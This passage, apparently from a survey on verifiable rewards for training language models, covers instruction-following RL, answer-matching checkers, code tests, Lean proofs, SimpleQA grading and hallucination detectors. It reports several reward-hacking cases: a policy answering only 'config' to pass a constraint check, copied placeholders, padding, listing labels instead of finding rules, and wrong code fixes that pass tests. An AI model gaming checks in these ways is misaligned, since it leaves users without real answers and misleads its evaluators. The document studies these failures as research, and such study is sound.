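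Yoon and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning mode, and the same Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues had started from. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Across the five setups, IF-RLVR raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell in every setup, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

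Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training. The constraints alone can't explain this drop, because the model had already met them with better answers. In one case, a user asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word repeated more than five times. The original model explained the function, passed, and scored 7 for quality. After IF-RLVR, the model's whole response was "config", which also passed but scored 1.

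Short answers pass such checks more easily because every additional word is another chance to break the rule. GRPO therefore favors short responses, even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Consistent with this, constraints on individual words, which were hardest for the original models, brought the largest gains in satisfaction, the largest losses in quality and much shorter responses. When the constraint is a minimum length, as in the flower shop prompt, the model can pad the answer instead.

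All these quality scores come from LLM judges, and the controlled experiment mostly used a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. No human ratings support the exact size of the drop. But a reader can see that the worst answers are bad without relying on a judge, since "config" doesn't explain anything.

### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what the reward leaves out. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response. The probability of a response, given both the request and the constraints, is:

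*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximizes:

log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The first term measures whether the response satisfies the constraints, which is what the checker tests and the only thing IF-RLVR rewards. The second measures how likely the response would be if the user had made the same request without constraints. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" scores well on the first term and very badly on the second, because hardly any model would give that answer to the request alone.

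To estimate the second, they use a frozen copy of the model from before training. They show it the request without the constraints and calculate the average log-probability it gives to each token of the response. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model without reasoning, this average fell from −1.50 to −5.91 during IF-RLVR, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

To fix this, Yoon and colleagues added a bonus that grows with this likelihood, but quality fell even further, from 3.98 to 1.91. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly repetitive. Once a text has repeated a phrase several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so each one raises the average log-likelihood per token. For example, 50 tokens that average −1.5, followed by 450 repeated tokens that average −0.1, have an overall average of −0.24. The policy could therefore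 get a larger bonus by repeating itself than by answering well.

Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a band. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The frozen copy scores both as answers to the request alone. The score of the constrained response, *ℓ*₀, is normally the lower one and sets the bottom of the band. The score of the unconstrained response, *ℓ*₁, sets the top. If *r* is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies and *ℓ* is its likelihood score, its reward is:

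- *r* if *ℓ* is below *ℓ*₀
- *r* plus a bonus of 0.1 if *ℓ* is between *ℓ*₀ and *ℓ*₁ and the response satisfies at least one constraint
- 0 if *ℓ* is above *ℓ*₁

(If *ℓ*₀ happens to be higher than *ℓ*₁, there is no bonus, and the reward is *r* up to *ℓ*₁ and 0 above it.)

Suppose the band runs from −1.5 to −1.0, and three responses all satisfy a prompt's one constraint. A response like "config" that scores −5 gets a reward of 1, a proper answer that scores −1.2 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one that scores −0.5 gets 0.

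The bonus is small, but GRPO scales advantages by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses to a prompt satisfy the constraint, with four inside the band and four below it, the four inside get an advantage of +1 and the four below get −1. CALIF therefore has a strong effect on prompts that the policy already passes, where ordinary IF-RLVR would provide no learning signal.

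Across the five setups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, and quality was 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51. It therefore kept less than half of IF-RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction. Results for the smallest model without reasoning show what each part of the reward does:

| Training reward | Constraints satisfied (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
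|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only (IF-RLVR) | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and a likelihood bonus with no ceiling | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, CALIF also gives the bonus to empty answers, and the result resembles IF-RLVR. Without the upper limit, responses become longer and worse. Yoon and colleagues also tried strengthening the usual KL penalty. A penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, less than one percentage point above where it started.

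CALIF assumes that the original model answers the request well. It can stop training from making answers emptier, but it offers little reward for improving on the original model's answers.

### Adding a preference reward or a check of intent

Other remedies use a second model to judge whether the response answers the request. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences. If a response satisfied at least one constraint, it gained 1 point when the reward model's score was above 7, roughly the average, and lost 0.5 otherwise. The resulting policy scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to the original model's 33.5. But it scored only 86.1 on IFEval, compared with 92.2 for a policy trained on the checks alone. On IFBench, which tests new constraints, it scored 30 compared with 44.6, losing most of the gain from training on the checks.

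CALIF had a similar result from the same starting model, scoring 29.78% on IFBench. The two experiments used different training prompts and quality measures, so they can't show which remedy is better. Both suggest that much of the improvement from IF-RLVR came from answers that neglected the request.

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to work out what the user wanted and decide whether the response provides it. For example, if a user asks for a blog post title inside double angle brackets, as in `<<title>>`, a policy can pass a pattern-matching check by copying `<<title>>` itself instead of writing a title. A response earns a reward only if it passes the judge's check and all the others.

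To measure reward hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts that invite known shortcuts, such as copying a placeholder or repeating one letter to reach a word count. A program checked the responses for these shortcuts, but its results never affected the reward, so training did not reward the policy for avoiding detection. The intent check reduced the share of trap prompts that produced a shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%. With only rule-based checks, the share peaked at 65.74%.

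Without the intent check, a model scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than the best complete system's 87.43%, but it took shortcuts much more often. A team that looked only at IFEval would have chosen the worse model. However, the trap prompts detect only shortcuts that their designers thought of.

An LLM judge adds computation to training because it has to process every response. CALIF needs only one extra pass through the frozen model, which the KL penalty already requires. Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a reward from a judge larger than the policy in two of their five setups. Training with the judge produced higher quality ratings in both (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), while training with CALIF satisfied more constraints. The quality comparison favored the judge, because its instructions during training were the same as those used for the final quality ratings.

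### A better answer can still be false

None of these experiments separately measured whether the constrained answers were true. Yoon and colleagues came closest, with a quality rating whose instructions list accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth and creativity. But the judge gives a single score for everything and receives no evidence to check facts against, so a detailed answer with a false statement can score higher than a short answer with none.

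One of the paper's examples contains such a statement. Asked to explain relativistic speed, a model trained with CALIF wrote that an object's mass increases and its time slows down as it approaches the speed of light, and that the "relativistic velocity addition formula" describes this. That formula describes how speeds combine, while the slowing of time follows from a different one. The judge gave this answer 7 out of 10, the original model's answer 5, and the nearly empty answer from IF-RLVR 2.

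Yoon and colleagues also ran ComplexBench, a benchmark with a category that covers usefulness and factuality together. Averaged over the five setups, the score in this category fell from 57.7 to 51.4 after IF-RLVR and was 57.6 after CALIF. Since the category combines both qualities, the drop could come entirely from answers that contained too little information to be useful. The MMLU scores in the other studies don't show whether a model's constrained responses are accurate either, because MMLU tests whether the model can choose the right answer to a separate question.

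The likelihood band would be a poor test of truth in any case. Suppose a 200-token answer about Leon Wildes says he died in 2023 instead of 2024, and the frozen model assigns twice as much probability to the right year. The error lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.0035, too little to move most answers out of the band. If the frozen model had learned the wrong year, as it might have from LittleSis, the false answer would score higher.

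## Checking against a stored answer, a test run or a register

A program can check content against stored answers, tests and registers because a person supplied the truth in advance, so the program only has to compare. Comparing is still difficult. When programs that match answers make mistakes, they usually reject correct answers, whereas programs that run tests usually accept wrong ones.

### Extract, normalize, compare

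Suppose the reference answer is "1/2" and a response concludes that the probability is 0.5. The checker has to find the answer, clean it up, and decide whether it equals the reference. To make the answer easy to find, designers usually tell the policy to put it inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, a test of checkers on math and science questions, gave this instruction and described a function that takes whatever is in the last box. A minimal version of the whole process looks like this:

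```python
import re
from fractions import Fraction

def extract(response):
    boxes = re.findall(r"\\boxed\{([^{}]*)\}", response)
    return boxes[-1] if boxes else None

def normalize(answer):
    return answer.replace(" ", "").strip().rstrip(".")

def same(answer, reference):
    a, b = normalize(answer), normalize(reference)
    if a == b:
        return True
    try:
        return Fraction(a) == Fraction(b)
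    except (ValueError, ZeroDivisionError):
        return False

def passes(response, reference):
    answer = extract(response)
    return answer is not None and same(answer, reference)
```

This accepts "0.5" because both strings convert to the same fraction. But the code still rejects some correct answers. `extract` doesn't allow braces inside the box, so it finds nothing in `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, which is how LaTeX users normally write one half. `normalize` leaves the percent sign in "50%", and `same` can't convert "one half" to a number.

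Published checkers handle many more cases, but they have similar problems. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection is therefore an error, and nobody has to label anything. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that they were designed to handle. Two of the four were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, yet they gave different results on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers.

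One checker rejected 25.4% of the rewrites between fractions and decimals, and another rejected 19.1%. Most of the errors came from more trivial differences. Both configurations of Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it with a period at the end, and spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default configuration's failures. Another checker never rejected a correct rewrite, but it crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. If the training code gives those responses a reward of 0, they become false negatives.

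The same checker also accepted wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, which is sensible for rounded decimals but not for counting questions, where an answer that is off by one is wrong. Because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly 0.01%, the checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

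Xin's percentages show that a score depends on the checker as well as the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a Tülu 3 project finding that the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points. Xin's percentages can't be used to predict how often a checker will fail in training, because models don't write these variants in the same proportions.

### Errors on answers that models wrote

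In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured errors on real responses. They sampled problems from four math training sets, had several models solve them, and used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference. Two people also labeled 1,000 examples, including some from a general science dataset, and GPT-4o's labels closely matched theirs (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.93).

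They then ran three rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. The math recall figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Checker | Precision, math | Recall, math | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
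|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

Precision is high because a wrong answer rarely matches the stored one. But the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of the right answers in math, and 42% to 65% in general science. One reference answer was π/4, and the checker rejected 45°, which is the same angle. Another was *C*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>4</sup>, the number of ways to choose four things from *n*, and the checker rejected the same formula written out as *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24.

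Science answers vary even more. *VerifyBench* (Li et al.) had annotators treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as equal, accept both systematic and common names for chemicals, and allow Latin, technical or everyday terms in biology. A rule-based checker would need a dictionary for each of these, and rules for converting units.

Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only the stronger models can solve, and whose answers the rules handle badly. This is a concern because training is supposed to make the policy stronger. One remedy is to keep the rules and send only the rejected answers to an LLM judge. This raised recall by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98% in most cases, but a policy can learn to fool some judges.

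All these figures measure agreement with the reference answer, so they don't count cases where the reference itself is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Zhu and Kang collected model answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels. Of these, 16.4% were actually correct, because the stored answer was incomplete or the comparison had failed. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a math and coding model, warns that parsing even a correct stored answer directly can change the mathematical expression.

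### Why tests accept wrong programs

Stored answers don't work well for code, since there are countless correct ways to write most programs. The checker instead runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with stored ones. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the policy writes:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    return numbers[-1]
```

A function meant to return the largest number in a list might return the last number instead. If the tests use only the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9], the function passes both. Adding [5, 1] would catch the mistake, but there will always be lists that nobody tested.

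Tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, while answer matching tends to err by rejecting right answers. A set of tests checks a program only on the chosen inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs still passes. Answer matching rejects a right answer if it is written in a form that the matching rules don't cover.

MBPP is a set of short Python problems that researchers often use for training and testing. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang found that MBPP's original tests accepted 15.30% of an untrained model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger set was sometimes too strict. On HumanEval, increasing the number of tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%.

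Tests for larger programs can be weak too. In SWE-bench Verified, models have to fix real bugs in software projects. Rajan built an automated attacker that kept trying until it found a fix known to be wrong that still passed the tests, and it succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. An ordinary model wouldn't submit wrong fixes that often, but training can also involve a great many attempts.

Stricter tests can reject correct code. When a language model wrote tests to close these gaps, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the project's own correct fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it, so a designer shouldn't assume that every test suite is too lenient.

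### What a checked proof certifies

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, which no set of tests can do. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a core program called the kernel checks them. In training, the prompt can contain a theorem written in Lean, and the policy earns a reward if the kernel accepts its proof, so no stored solution is needed.

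However, the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean. A person or, often, a language model has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation preserves the problem's intended meaning.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 equals 0. Karazoupis wrote a version which in effect says that, for every even *n* from 6 upward, there are primes *p* and *q* with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, this means *p* + *q* = *n*. In Lean, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every such *n*, because 6 − *n* is 0 whenever *n* is at least 6. The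 proof correctly passed all six kernel checks, because the formal statement is true, but that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture.

Karazoupis planted this error on purpose, but similar ones occur by accident. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The other findings are mostly warnings about risky patterns, such as division without a guard against zero, and some are harmless. A fault that appears in several versions is also counted more than once, so the count isn't the number of faulty problems.

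Some faults make a problem easier. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the second part. An AI system called Aristotle solved another problem, posed by Paul Erdős, with a trivial proof. This was possible because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until then.

Other faults make a problem impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults and gave both versions to two models. Neither model solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but after correction one model solved three and the other solved two. A policy trained on faulty statements can therefore be rewarded for proving the wrong thing, or get no reward however well it reasons.

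The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let one command report success without a properly checked proof, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, says that checked code is an important signal but that AI-written code needs further tests first.

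A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof published with it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. The formal theorem still stands, but it doesn't verify the steps of the written argument. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a *Quanta Magazine* column, describes a similar case involving an AI-written paper about the six-dimensional sphere. A formal proof made mathematicians confident in the result, but work to connect it to the written proof had only just begun.

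### Short questions with one stored answer

Factual questions can have reference answers too. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the stored answer is Michio Sugeno.

SimpleQA avoids free wording and unsettled facts mainly through its choice of questions. Each question had to have a single answer that wouldn't change, so a writer had to ask "which city" instead of "where", and name the season when asking about a character in a television series. One person wrote the question and answer with a supporting web page, and another answered the question independently. The question was kept only if the answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. At least one of four responses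 from OpenAI models also had to be wrong, so SimpleQA scores don't show how often models are wrong on ordinary questions.

Even with such short answers, Wei and colleagues used a language model as the grader. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play in the 2022 World Cup match against Argentina, and the stored answer is Wout Weghorst. The response "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" is correct, but a program that requires an exact match would reject it. A program that only searches for the name would accept it, but would also accept "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", which is wrong. So the grader has to interpret the whole response. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, they disagreed with only two of the grades.

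A rule-based checker could handle some of these questions if the policy had to answer in a fixed format. About a third of the stored answers are dates and another 15% are numbers, and ordinary code can parse both. Names of people and places are harder to check because of nicknames, initials and different spellings.

*Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information from a model's context in its weights, also uses an LLM judge to grade SimpleQA, but its prompt counts incomplete answers as incorrect. Wei and colleagues count an incomplete answer as "not attempted" if it doesn't contradict the reference. The same response can therefore get different grades, which matters if wrong answers are penalized more than abstentions.

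The stored answers also contain errors. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers as wrong. The grader was mistaken about 15 of them, and the third person had made errors in 13. The other 28 were due to problems with the questions or stored answers, so Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3%. For one question, reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Another was about when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which was there in both 2014 and 2015.

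A 3% error rate has little effect on a comparison between a model that scores 40% and one that scores 60%. It matters more when scores are near 100%, because a model that gives the true answer to every question could still lose points.

Stored answers can also go out of date. SimpleQA mostly avoids this by excluding facts that change, but users ask about those facts too, and someone has to keep a checker's answers to them current. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a set of rules, written as code, to determine the right decision in each of 124,416 situations. An outdated copy missing one rule gave the wrong decision in about 10% of them.

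### Looking up citations and packages

A program can check whether a cited paper exists by searching an index of published papers. In a Stanford student project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal used the result of such a search as the reward for training Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions.

If a reference includes a DOI, which is a permanent identifier for a publication, the program looks it up in the index Crossref and compares the titles. If there is no DOI or the lookup fails, it searches Crossref and another index, OpenAlex, by title and author. It scores each candidate by how closely it matches the reference:

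score = (2*t* + *a*)/3 + *y* + 0.3*j*

Here *t*, *a* and *j* are the similarities of the titles, authors and journals, each out of 100, and *y* is a bonus of up to 40 for a matching year. The reference counts as real if the score is at least 70 and the title similarity is above 70.

On a test set of 47 references, the program accepted no fake ones and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. This is weak evidence that it never accepts a fake, because the set contained few fakes. The program accepted 35 references, all real, so at most 12 were fake, and a checker that wrongly accepts 22% of fakes would still reject all 12 about one time in twenty. The formula would also pass a reference with the right year and a title 75% similar to a real one, even if the authors and journal were completely wrong, because it would score 50 + 40 = 90.

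Goyal gave each answer a reward equal to the number of valid references minus twice the number of invalid ones, all divided by the total number of references, with a small deduction for sentences without citations. An answer with no references got −1. At the best point in training, the share of references that the program judged invalid on 40 test questions had fallen modestly, from 85.5% to 76.7%.

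The reward also had a loophole, because an answer that cited nothing scored −1. Ignoring the small deduction, an answer with citations scored higher only if more than a third of them were valid, and the trained model never got close to that. Its average reward was −1.31, so it would have done better by citing nothing. It didn't learn to do this and continued to give more than seven references per answer, but a longer run or a different policy might have led to that behavior.

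The references also changed in ways the reward wasn't meant to encourage. The share with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%, and a reference without one is harder to look up. On one specialized question, the model increasingly cited famous papers about something else. The program accepted them because they exist. It never compared a paper with the sentence that cited it, and an index of titles and authors wouldn't contain enough information to do so.

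Software packages allow a similar check. If a policy writes code that installs a Python package, a program can look up the name in PyPI, the public index of such packages. This catches invented names, but it can't show that the package does what the response says or contains the function that the code calls. A simple program could also reject correct code by looking up the wrong name, since the package that programmers import as `sklearn` is listed as `scikit-learn`. And since anyone can register an unused name, a name that a model invented last year might belong to a real package today, and that package might be malicious.

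### What a right answer leaves unchecked

The responses in *VerifyBench* averaged 4,553 tokens. A checker that reads only the final boxed answer skips nearly all of that text, including any faulty steps or lucky guesses.

A model can also skip the reasoning that the task was meant to require. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model must infer a general rule from labeled examples, but the checker tests only whether the answer produces the correct labels. Models trained with RLVR often listed each example's label instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

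*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured this limitation. The right decisions came from known rules, so a program could tell whether an explanation gave the actual reasons for a decision. A checker that looked only at the decision did no better than chance at ranking explanations that gave the actual reasons above ones that gave other reasons, choosing wrongly 50.4% of the time.

The same problem affects any other facts in the response. The grading prompt in *Cortex* requires the judge to mark an answer incorrect if it adds a false claim, but the judge has only the question, the stored answer and the response. Suppose the response is that Michio Sugeno received the award in 2010 at a ceremony in Barcelona. The judge can compare the name with the stored answer, but it can check the location only against its own memory.

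## Detecting hallucinations in free text

A long response may contain dozens of details like the location of Michio Sugeno's award ceremony, and nobody can prepare a reference answer for all of them. Most hallucination detectors therefore split the response into claims and search for evidence about each one. Others use only the model's own behavior to estimate whether it was guessing.

### Splitting a response and checking the pieces

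The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the response into atomic claims, each a single statement that someone could judge on its own.
2. Drop the claims that nobody could check, such as opinions.
3. Retrieve evidence about each remaining claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score, usually factual precision, which is the share of claims that the judge accepts as supported.

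A language model normally does the splitting, filtering and judging, and often writes the search queries too.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach with *FActScore*, which they tested on short biographies. Human checkers found support for only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. In the automatic version, a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and a language model judges each claim against them. The best variant's estimate of a model's average score was within two percentage points of the human figure.

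Google DeepMind's Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE, 2024) checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. It then writes up to five search queries for each remaining claim, using earlier results to choose the next query. SAFE agreed with paid human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Its developers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

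Neither tool had a step for removing claims that no evidence could settle. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. It also gives the extractor the neighboring sentences to help identify what words like "he" and "it" refer to.

The basic procedure has changed little since then. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) reports that most work on long answers still uses SAFE. Its own detector follows the same steps but retrieves better evidence. SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine displays, while the newer detector opens web pages and PDFs, and searches for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if a language model decides it has enough evidence.

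A detector that checks faithfulness instead of truth doesn't have to search for evidence, because it compares the answer with documents it already has. This is the usual situation in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The company Vectara has ranked models on faithfulness since 2023 using HHEM, a model trained specifically to detect hallucinations. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still frequently contradict the documents or add unsupported claims.

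### A four-sentence biography

Suppose a policy answers the question about Leon Wildes like this:

> Leon Wildes was a New York immigration lawyer who defended John Lennon against deportation. He fought the case for nearly four years, until an appeals court ruled for Lennon in October 1975. He published a book about it in 2010 and died in January 2024. He was the finest immigration lawyer of his generation.

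The book came out in 2016, so one date is wrong. A sensible splitter would produce seven claims:

| Claim | Correct verdict | How a detector could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wildes was a New York immigration lawyer | Supported | Unlikely to, since nearly any source about him confirms this |
| Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation | Supported | Unlikely to, for the same reason |
| The case lasted nearly four years | Supported, by TheWrap's count | LittleSis describes a five-year period |
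| An appeals court ruled for Lennon in October 1975 | Supported | A snippet may mention the case but leave out the ruling |
| Wildes published a book about the case in 2010 | Not supported | A snippet may confirm the book but leave out the year |
| Wildes died in January 2024 | Supported | LittleSis gives the year as 2023 |
| Wildes was the finest immigration lawyer of his generation | Drop (opinion) | The detector may keep it and find praise on a law firm's website |

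Even splitting the text into claims involves choices. The third sentence refers to the case only as "it", so a splitter that copies the pronouns could produce "He published a book about it in 2010", which is useless as a search query. A splitter can also divide the text too finely, for example by turning the first sentence into five claims instead of two: Wildes was a lawyer, he practiced immigration law, he worked in New York, he defended Lennon, and Lennon faced deportation. All five are true, so the biography's factual precision rises from 5/6 (83%) to 8/9 (89%), although its text hasn't changed.

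A splitter can also extract claims that the text doesn't make. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tried checking a model's reasoning as well as its answer. They suspect that the checker sometimes mistook tentative ideas, which the model later corrected, for final claims.

Filtering also affects the score. If the detector keeps the opinion in the last sentence and finds no support for it, factual precision falls from 83% to 71%. But a filter that is too strict might drop "nearly four years" as too vague to check, even though a search could easily show the error if the response had instead given "nearly ten years".

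The search can then cause errors. Fan and colleagues point out that a snippet may omit the passage that supports a true claim, so that the judge rejects it, or may be worded ambiguously enough to make a false claim look right. In the biography, a snippet that mentions Wildes's book about Lennon without a date could lead a judge to accept 2010 as the date.

Even with good evidence, the judge has to interpret it. A hasty judge might reject "nearly four years" just because LittleSis describes five.

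Errors can also cancel out in the final score. Suppose the detector finds the LittleSis entry and rejects the true date of death, but accepts the false date for the book. It accepts five of the six claims, which gives the correct factual precision of 83%, even though two verdicts are wrong. So FActScore's accurate averages don't show that its individual verdicts are equally accurate. The average may be enough for a team comparing two models, but a user who wants to know which date to distrust needs the individual verdicts.

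Factual precision also ignores what the response leaves out. A biography that stops after one true sentence scores 100%. Wang and colleagues count a long-form answer with no claims as correct, because it contains nothing false. Martin Monperrus, a researcher, asks models for his own biography and checks the answers himself. One model replied that there was no widely recognized figure of that name. He agreed that this was correct, but counted it as a different kind of failure.

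Chen and colleagues explain that measuring completeness is difficult because nobody can easily list every relevant fact. SAFE's developers proposed a rough substitute, which VeriScore also uses. The designer picks a number *K* of supported claims that a reader would want. If the response has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, then:

- Precision *P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)
- Recall *R* = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1
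- F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With *K* set at 10, the full biography has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.63. The first sentence alone has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.2, so it scores 0.33. The full biography now correctly ranks higher, but recall counts any supported claim, however trivial.

### Compared with a word count

Unlike a word-count program, a claim detector may give different results for the same text, because a language model can split the text differently on a second run and a search engine can return different pages. Teams can reduce this variation by keeping the same model version, turning off random sampling and saving the retrieved evidence. They should do this before comparing two policies, since otherwise part of the difference in their scores may come from the detector.

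Even a model's developer can have trouble settling on its hallucination rate. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra from one afternoon. The early copies gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but by 5:20 p.m. the figure was 2%, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance. Developers can also disagree about what counts as a word, but once they agree on a definition, counting the words in an answer requires little estimation.

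The correct verdict on a claim can also change with time and place. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked chatbots 22 questions repeatedly over ten weeks and scored the answers. Some answers presented outdated information as current. Others described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. A detector that finds last year's official page would accept an outdated answer, and one that finds the English rule might reject a correct answer for Scotland. To avoid these errors, a detector needs the date of the question and the user's location.

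Claim detection also takes much more time and computation. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. At Meta, Chen and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds, mainly by running requests in parallel. Their version extracts claims from all the sentences in one batch, judges the claims in another, and runs many searches at once. A pool of servers runs the 70-billion-parameter model that extracts and judges the claims. This shortens the wait, but a language model still has to process every sentence and judge every claim.

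DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million scored responses. Checking them one at a time would take about 20 years at two minutes each, or about ten months at five seconds each. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 in search fees to check ten responses. At that rate, searches for all 5.3 million would cost about $58,000, not including the cost of the language model. A large developer could afford this, but using code to count the words in each response costs almost nothing.

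Small error rates also add up over a long response. Suppose a response has 50 claims, all true, and the detector has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The chance that it accepts all 50 is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. If the designer requires every claim to pass, the detector will fail about 64% of such responses, even though measured factual precision falls only from 100% to 98% on average.

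This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which may be unrealistic. Wang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on LongFact, a set of questions that Google DeepMind released with SAFE. The responses averaged 23.3 claims, of which 84.7% were correct. If errors were independent, only about 2% of responses of that length would have no errors, but 32.0% of the model's responses had none. So the errors were probably concentrated in certain responses, although differences in length could explain some of the gap.

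Most of those errors presumably came from the model, not the detector. A detector's errors could also cluster, for instance if one unreliable web page affects several claims about the same person. Fewer responses would then get a false alarm, but those that did would tend to get several.

### Detecting a guess without looking anything up

Searching is slow partly because the detector checks every statement the policy makes. Other methods use the policy itself as a source of information. If it has learned when Wildes published his book, it should usually give the same year when asked again, whereas if it is guessing, it may give a different year each time.

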